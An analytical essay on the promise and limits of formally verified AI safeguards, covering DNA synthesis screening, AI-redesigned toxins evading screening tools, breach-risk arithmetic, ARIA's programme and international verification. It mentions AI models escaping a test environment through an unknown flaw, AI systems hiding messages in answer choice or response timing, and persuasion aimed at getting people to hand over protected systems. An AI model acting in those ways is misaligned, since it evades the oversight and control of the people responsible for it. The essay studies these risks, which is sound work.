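Engineers can prove this about the control program much as they would for the electronic lock. The proof assumes that the machine's physical parts carry out the program's commands and that the owner cannot bypass the check, which calls for a tamper-detecting enclosure. It also assumes that nobody can change the list without permission and that the board has not approved something dangerous by mistake.

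A machine that makes only approved sequences will refuse almost everything. There are 4^50, or about 10^30, sequences of just 50 letters, and no board could review more than a tiny fraction of them. This restriction is acceptable for a factory that makes the same few products every day, but not for a laboratory whose job is to try new sequences. With a list of banned sequences instead, the machine will make almost anything, including dangerous sequences that nobody has listed.

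### Refusing anything dangerous

For the second meaning, engineers would need a formula that takes any sequence and returns "dangerous" or "not dangerous", and nobody has one. Whether a sequence is dangerous depends on what it does in a living organism, and often on what people do with it. Hatfield-Dodds made this point with a challenge to write a specification for a biology laboratory that blocks unsafe outcomes without also blocking the work of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who studies how to prevent biological disasters.

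Ammann instead proposes a test that overestimates the danger, to be on the safe side. To infect someone, a virus has to get into their cells. So a computer could take each protein the virus makes and each protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether the pair could let the virus in. Each model would cover only a patch of the cell's surface about 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair could let it in, the virus cannot infect people, and there is no need to simulate a whole body. The test would also reject some useful things, such as certain gene therapies, and Ammann accepts that it is too hard for current technology.

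This greatly reduces the problem but does not solve it. The heater calculation is safe because its errors can only make the calculated temperature too high. Software that predicts how proteins interact can be wrong in either direction, with no proved limit on its errors. The test also covers only infection of human cells, so toxins and crop diseases would need separate models.

### How screening works now

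Companies that sell synthetic DNA already screen orders, using methods between matching against an exact list and judging what the DNA would do. According to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, they compare each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and people review any order that is too similar to an entry. They also check who the customer is and whether the stated purpose is plausible.

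SecureDNA, a free screening system that Esvelt helped to found, adds cryptography so that customers don't have to reveal their orders and the list of hazards stays secret. In outline, it works like this:

1. The company's computer turns a stretch of the order into a number h and raises it to a secret random power r.
2. SecureDNA's servers raise the result to their own secret power k. They cannot work out h, because they don't know r.
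3. The company's computer undoes r, which leaves h^k.
4. A database that stores every hazard in the same scrambled form looks for a match.

The arithmetic uses a number system in which nobody knows a practical way to work out the secret power from the result. Under stated assumptions, cryptographers can prove that such a protocol finds the right matches and keeps both sides' secrets, but they can't prove that the list of hazards is complete.

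Even what belongs on the list depends partly on definition. The US standards agency NIST sent the same test sequences to the makers of several screening tools, without revealing which ones it considered hazardous. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* reports that every tool caught more than 95% of the hazardous ones. Where the tools disagreed, the causes included different definitions of a "sequence of concern" and different screening methods.

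### AI-redesigned proteins

In a study published in *Science* in 2025 and summarised in *The Paraphrase Project*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues used freely available AI design software to alter dangerous proteins so that they no longer resembled their entries in the database. They then checked whether the screening tools used by DNA companies would flag the altered versions. They never made the proteins, so they had to estimate which versions would still function.

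Some of the tools could not reliably detect the altered versions. One flagged only about 23% of them, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. After the developers improved their software, the tools detected an average of 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to work, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues report in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*. eWeek gives an average of 72% after the fix, apparently because it also includes versions less likely to work.

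The improved tools have remained effective so far. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, July 2026) reported that two of four tools could reliably recognise stretches as short as 50 letters from such redesigned sequences, and that newer versions of the other two had improved. Laboratory work with harmless proteins also suggests that it may be hard for today's design software to make a protein that both works and escapes detection by the updated tools.

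This is good evidence about current software, but the 97% figure was measured on a particular set of proteins and is not a limit on what an attacker could achieve. Wittmann and colleagues expect tools that rely on similarity to become less effective as design software improves. They want tools that predict function directly, but none is ready for use. According to *ADAPT*, an earlier US research programme, FunGCAT, took only "initial steps" in that direction. Nobody knows whether such predictions are possible for very short sequences.

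According to *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era*, the UK, the US, New Zealand and the EU have all put forward guidance or legislation on screening, but these efforts too still concentrate on comparing orders with databases of pathogens. The US framework of 2024 asks for tools that recognise hazardous stretches of 200 letters and recommends that they recognise stretches of 50 by October 2026, but a presidential order in May 2025 told officials to revise or replace it. Some DNA companies don't screen orders at all, according to eWeek, and better software will not change that unless a law requires them to use it.

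### Which physical claims admit proof

| Claim | What the proof depends on | Can engineers prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| A chip is within 150·t km of a server | The speed of light, a secret key, an accurate clock | Yes |
| A tank of water stays below a set average temperature | The heater's maximum power and no other source of heat | Yes |
| A drone stays inside its area | Minimum braking power and a limit on position error | Yes, but not against forged satellite signals |
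| A synthesiser starts only approved jobs | The list, and hardware that the owner cannot bypass | Yes, for the control program |
| Nobody can pick a lock | A list of everything an attacker can do and observe | Perhaps, for a stated list, but apparently nobody has |
| A synthesiser makes nothing dangerous | A definition of "dangerous" | No |

Ammann is right about the first three claims. Each sets a limit on something people can measure, and a simple physical law gives a bound that errs on the safe side. The approved list, by contrast, works because it replaces a question about biology with a comparison between two strings of letters.

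Dickson is right about the last claim, and stronger AI provers won't change that on their own, because there is no statement for them to prove. The lock is the case where more work could settle something. Its parts are few and well understood, so a team could list possible attacks, prove a design secure against them and give copies of the lock to lockpickers. If somebody opened one, the team could find out whether the attack was missing from the list or the model of the metal was wrong.

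## Is a partial guarantee worth having?

Supporters of narrow guarantees claim that proved components would prevent a good deal of harm, and that building them is a sensible use of limited money and talent. They don't claim that a proved login program would make AI safe. Critics mostly accept that some of these proofs are possible, but doubt that they cover the parts where things go wrong.

### What a proof leaves open

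Tegmark and Omohundro recommended starting with problems like computer security because they are easy to specify and the benefits would be immediate. For example, a bank gains from a login program without exploitable bugs even if nobody proves anything about an AI system.

*Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) distinguishes between the properties people want, the specification meant to ensure them, the program, and what happens in reality. A proof connects the specification to the program, but leaves gaps between the desired properties and the specification, and between the program and reality. Hatfield-Dodds isn't hostile to formal methods, and maintains Hypothesis, a tool with about a million users that tests programs on randomly generated inputs.

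Suppose engineers prove that a hospital pump delivers exactly the dose a nurse types in. If the nurse types 50 instead of 5, the proof still holds, but the patient gets ten times the intended dose. A maximum dose in the specification would catch that mistake, but not a wrong dose below the maximum. In the 2024 online debate about provable safety, Hatfield-Dodds argued that safety is a property of the whole system, including the people around it. Hatfield-Dodds would therefore rather see researchers work directly on threat modelling, which means listing the harms they fear and asking why each would or wouldn't happen.

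Omohundro replied that Hatfield-Dodds had the implication backwards. His claim was that a complex system without a proof is very likely to be unsafe, because powerful AI systems will find and exploit every weakness, not that a proof makes safety easy. "Very likely" may be too strong for well-tested code, since researchers who verified parts of Rust's standard library found no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerabilities. Even if Omohundro is right, his argument shows only that proof is necessary, not that it is sufficient, so it doesn't answer the point about the nurse.

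Engineers also need to use the two methods together. They can't write an adversary model without threat modelling, and they can't tell from a list of threats that includes "buffer overflow" whether their program still has one.

### The route nobody has proved

A burglar who finds a steel door may try the window. The following calculation uses invented figures to show how much this matters. Suppose that in any year a company has a 10% risk of a break-in through a software flaw, a 10% risk through stolen credentials and a 5% risk through an insider. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one breach is

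1 − (0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 23%.

If proof eliminates the software flaws completely, this falls to

1 − (0.90 × 0.95) = 14.5%.

So a perfect guarantee against one of the two largest risks removes a little over a third of the total risk. The company's average wait for its first breach would rise from 4.3 years, at 23% a year, to 6.9 years, at 14.5%. The delay is useful, but if the company has to protect something that a thief needs to steal only once, such as a model's weights, the risk over ten years is still 79%, down from 93%.

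The assumption of independence also favours the proof, because attackers who can't find a software flaw may put more effort into stealing credentials:

| Invented scenario | Software | Credentials | Insider | Any breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No proof | 10% | 10% | 5% | 23.0% |
| Proof, and attackers give up | 0% | 10% | 5% | 14.5% |
| Proof, and some attackers switch | 0% | 14.5% | 5% | 18.8% |
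| Proof, and enough switch to cancel the benefit | 0% | 19% | 5% | 23.0% |
| No proof, but better protection for credentials | 10% | 5% | 5% | 18.8% |

The benefit disappears only if the credential risk almost doubles. How realistic that is depends on how easily attackers can switch from software flaws to credentials. Someone who exploits a flaw in a thousand companies at once can't bribe an employee in each of them, so proof should work better against mass attacks than against a spy agency with one target. But AI makes it easier to trick a thousand help desks into resetting passwords.

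False confidence can produce the same result even if attackers don't change their behaviour. If managers hear "formally verified" and stop worrying about passwords, the credential risk could rise just as much. This danger is real because some companies have already claimed more than they proved. In the online debate, Wei Dai, a cryptographer who proposed a form of digital money in 1998, before Bitcoin, raised a deeper version of the problem. Even after decades of work on security proofs, cryptographers still discover that a proof or its definition of "secure" was wrong.

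Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Security Priorities* that attack exercises can also give a false sense of security, because organisations often give the testers too few resources or forbid realistic attacks. A proof at least has to state its assumptions, but this helps only if people read them.

The word "guaranteed" is part of the problem. In the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one researcher who works on the approach called the name a misnomer and compared the method to Swiss cheese. Safety engineers commonly picture each defence as a slice with holes. Several slices together stop most accidents if the holes don't line up, and a proof removes some of the holes from one slice.

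### Hardening against AI-assisted attacks

Goldhaber and Omohundro argued in 2024 that provably secure infrastructure would give human criminals and rogue AI systems less to attack. They expected the public to demand such infrastructure after the first major AI-powered attack, perhaps on a power grid, and wanted plans ready before then. Gekker and colleagues make a similar case for the computers that run AI agents. They argue that people won't be able to watch more than a small fraction of what large numbers of fast agents do, so proved limits would help even if they covered only some of the ways agents could cause trouble.

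Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives another reason to prefer proof to AI tools that look for bugs. Such tools are as useful to attackers as to defenders, so both sides keep searching. If engineers prove that a program has no bugs of a certain kind, neither side can find any. The argument is sound for the proved code, but it somewhat understates the value of bug-finding tools, because developers can use them to search a program before they release it to anyone else.

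Organisations can also harden their systems without proving anything, for example by installing updates promptly and asking for a second form of identification at login. For an organisation that hasn't taken those steps, a verified kernel is probably the wrong thing to buy first.

But no organisation can install an update for a flaw its supplier hasn't found, such as the one OpenAI's models used to escape their test environment in 2026. As more organisations adopt good practice and AI gets better at finding new flaws, a larger share of successful attacks should exploit flaws that suppliers don't know about, which would make proof more valuable.

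People also disagree about whether this work counts as AI safety. One commenter on Ammann's reply welcomed better software security but said it was "not really an AI safety agenda", then conceded that it could be part of one. Another answered that a developer might build a well-behaved AI system and then lose a copy to a hostile state, which could use it for the opposite purpose. The second commenter has the better argument, at least for the companies that hold the weights, because training a model to behave well doesn't stop a thief from retraining it.

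### Early successes and ARIA's change of course

Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that success with easier targets would encourage work on harder ones. A verified helicopter computer, for instance, gives engineers tools, experience and evidence they can show funders.

The trouble with this argument is that easy targets such as kernels are easy because they have precise specifications. "Don't harm people" has no such specification, so verifying a kernel is little evidence that we could verify that an AI won't harm people. Dickson makes much the same point about physical systems in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Experience so far fits this objection fairly well, since proofs about software have become far easier to produce, but apparently nobody has produced even a provably unpickable lock.

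Omohundro blames a 1979 article by three leading computer scientists, who argued against formal verification, for setting computer science back by decades. That is hard to test, because verification was also extremely expensive for most of that time, which would have discouraged people whatever the article said.

ARIA, which funds the British programme Safeguarded AI, recently shifted it from the ambitious aim of a verified gatekeeper towards the narrower one of cybersecurity. It did so partly because international agreement had come to look less likely. Ammann, who now directs the programme, says another reason was that AI improved faster than expected. ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have spent £18 million on fine-tuning AI models (training them further for a particular purpose) and moved the money to tools for modelling and proof.

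The tools are open source by default. One group of projects is developing a common mathematical language for systems that mix software, physical processes and chance. Another group is building a database in which many AI agents can work on the same proof at once. The database would accept a new theorem only after checking its proof, and after a change it would recheck only the parts affected. Other projects are designing ways for people to inspect specifications and decide which risks are acceptable.

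The second half of the programme applies these methods to real systems. ARIA is looking for problems where success could eventually be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. Its examples include operating-system kernels, processors, medical devices and electricity grid management. As of May 2026, ARIA had fully funded the tools but had not yet allocated all the money for applications. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

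ARIA's decision is evidence of what an informed funder considers achievable, not evidence that the safeguards work. It both supports and weakens the stepping-stone argument, because ARIA still hopes that successful demonstrations will change what engineers and governments attempt but no longer expects them to produce an international agreement soon enough.

The new plan also responds to the critics' main concern. Ammann writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, so people must examine them with particular care. Much of the work on inspection tools is meant to help by showing people surprising consequences of what they have written. For the pump, such a tool might show that the specification allows a dose of 50.

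### Proofs that rivals can check

Suppose two countries agree to limit the computation used to train any AI model. If one of them reports that its own tests show compliance, the other has little reason to believe it, and inspecting the model and the tests would expose commercial and military secrets. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a formal proof would avoid this problem, because anyone can check it without trusting the person who wrote it. It could be a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

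Dickson objects that nobody can easily tell whether a proof describes the machine in front of them. A rival could present a perfect proof about one computer and run a different one. Ammann's answer is to tie the proof to the machine cryptographically, using protected hardware such as flexHEG.

That answer depends on hardware that isn't yet reliable. Researchers have extracted attestation keys from commercial servers with equipment costing under $1,000, and a government could spend far more. In a more cautious 2026 plan, Ammann says that giving outsiders good reason to believe a proof belongs to the system in question is an open challenge, and that existing methods need further work.

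The argument is much stronger for software that both sides can build themselves. The two sides could agree on the program that inspectors will use, check its proof separately, compile it on their own computers and compare the results. Each side would still need inspections to confirm that the other was running it, but neither would have to trust the other's claims about what the program does.

### Persuasion, copied models and the case for a pause

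Goldhaber and Omohundro presented provable safety partly as an alternative to pausing AI development. They considered a pause unstable because other countries could gain an advantage by speeding up.

Wei Dai didn't see how narrow provable safeguards could be an alternative. When Omohundro suggested proving that voting systems and prediction markets follow their rules, Wei Dai replied that this would not protect against AI-designed bioweapons or stop an AI system from talking people out of their own goals. Even if every proof about a system's security were correct, a convincing but false argument could still persuade someone with access to hand over everything it protects.

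Ammann has proposed a partial defence against hidden messages, though it works only for some tasks. An AI system can hide information in its choice between equally good answers. For example, ten deliveries can be made in 10! = 3,628,800 different orders, so if any order is acceptable, the choice can carry almost 22 bits of information. If the task is instead to find the cheapest order, and the system must prove that its answer is the only correct one, it can only give that answer or refuse. According to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, this limits the system's influence to one bit.

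Commenters pointed out that the system could still send information by varying how long it takes to answer. One also asked how much valuable work has a single provable answer. Advice, teaching and conversation don't, and persuasion is most likely there.

AI on other hardware is just as hard to reach, because a licence check has no effect on a model running on an unlicensed chip. Omohundro accepts that this problem is growing. Governments could control powerful AI more easily if it always needed enormous data centres, but small models that are good at mathematics suggest that even a phone might eventually run something harmful. Omohundro concludes that the world's infrastructure has to withstand such systems, whoever runs them. Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that developers could avoid the danger by releasing only AI tools that take no actions of their own. A user can turn a tool into an agent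 by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answer.

Omohundro replied to Wei Dai that the modest proofs are only a first stage, but that nobody could build the stronger protections without them. Omohundro would welcome a pause and signed an open letter calling for one, but thinks the letter didn't slow development. Omohundro thinks a pause would give people a little time at best, and that they should use it to build provable safeguards. Another participant answered that even a temporary pause can be useful, because fewer people would be working on dangerous systems in the meantime.

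Wei Dai's objection succeeds against the claim that narrow guarantees could replace a pause. It doesn't show that the guarantees are useless, and a pause might depend on them. Governments that agreed to stop training larger models would want to know where the chips were and what they were being used for, and would need to protect existing models from theft.

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that supporters talk about closed, well-understood areas such as power grids when they discuss whether proof is feasible, but about the dangers of powerful AI in general when they discuss why it matters. Ammann replies that many narrow applications could together cover a wide area. That is true for infrastructure, but putting proven safeguards on many power stations wouldn't make a chatbot less persuasive. A fair assessment should count only the harms that each safeguard covers.

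### What else the money could buy

In the hypothetical breach calculation, halving the risk from stolen credentials does half as much good as eliminating software flaws. If halving the credential risk costs less than half as much as eliminating the flaws, the company should do it first.

Gekker and colleagues tried to make this kind of comparison for AI security as a whole. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society rated the importance of possible projects, and seven other experts judged how difficult they would be. The researchers then calculated

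cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

Formal verification came ninth for importance in the published ranking, but its cost-effectiveness score was only 0.03, tied with two other projects for second-lowest of the twenty on the shortlist. A public library of security advice had the highest cost-effectiveness score, 2.29, although the experts considered it much less important. Setting standards for attack exercises also scored well, at 1.27.

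These scores are a reason to doubt that formal verification should come first, but they are rough. The "+ 1" in the formula divides the credit equally among all projects with the same aim. That makes sense if ten teams are writing the same guide, but less sense if they are proving ten different components secure. The importance scale turns the top mark into 100 points and the next one into 10, so a few enthusiasts can change the result. Estimates of effort also go out of date quickly when AI is making proofs easier to produce, and Gekker and colleagues themselves expect this to make verification practical on a larger scale.

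Some of the researchers also have a financial interest. Three work for Irregular, which sells attack exercises and security audits, and another co-founded Watertight AI, whose products closely relate to the recommendations on AI agents and formal verification. They disclosed these interests, and independent reviewers checked the paper for bias.

The formula also leaves out how widely a proof can be reused. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a proof for a cryptographic library costs £2 million and 10,000 organisations use the library. That is £200 per organisation, and another 10,000 users would halve it. By contrast, training employees to recognise fraudulent phone calls costs every organisation money every year. Public funding for proof therefore makes most sense for software that almost everyone shares, while an individual company will usually get more from protecting its passwords.
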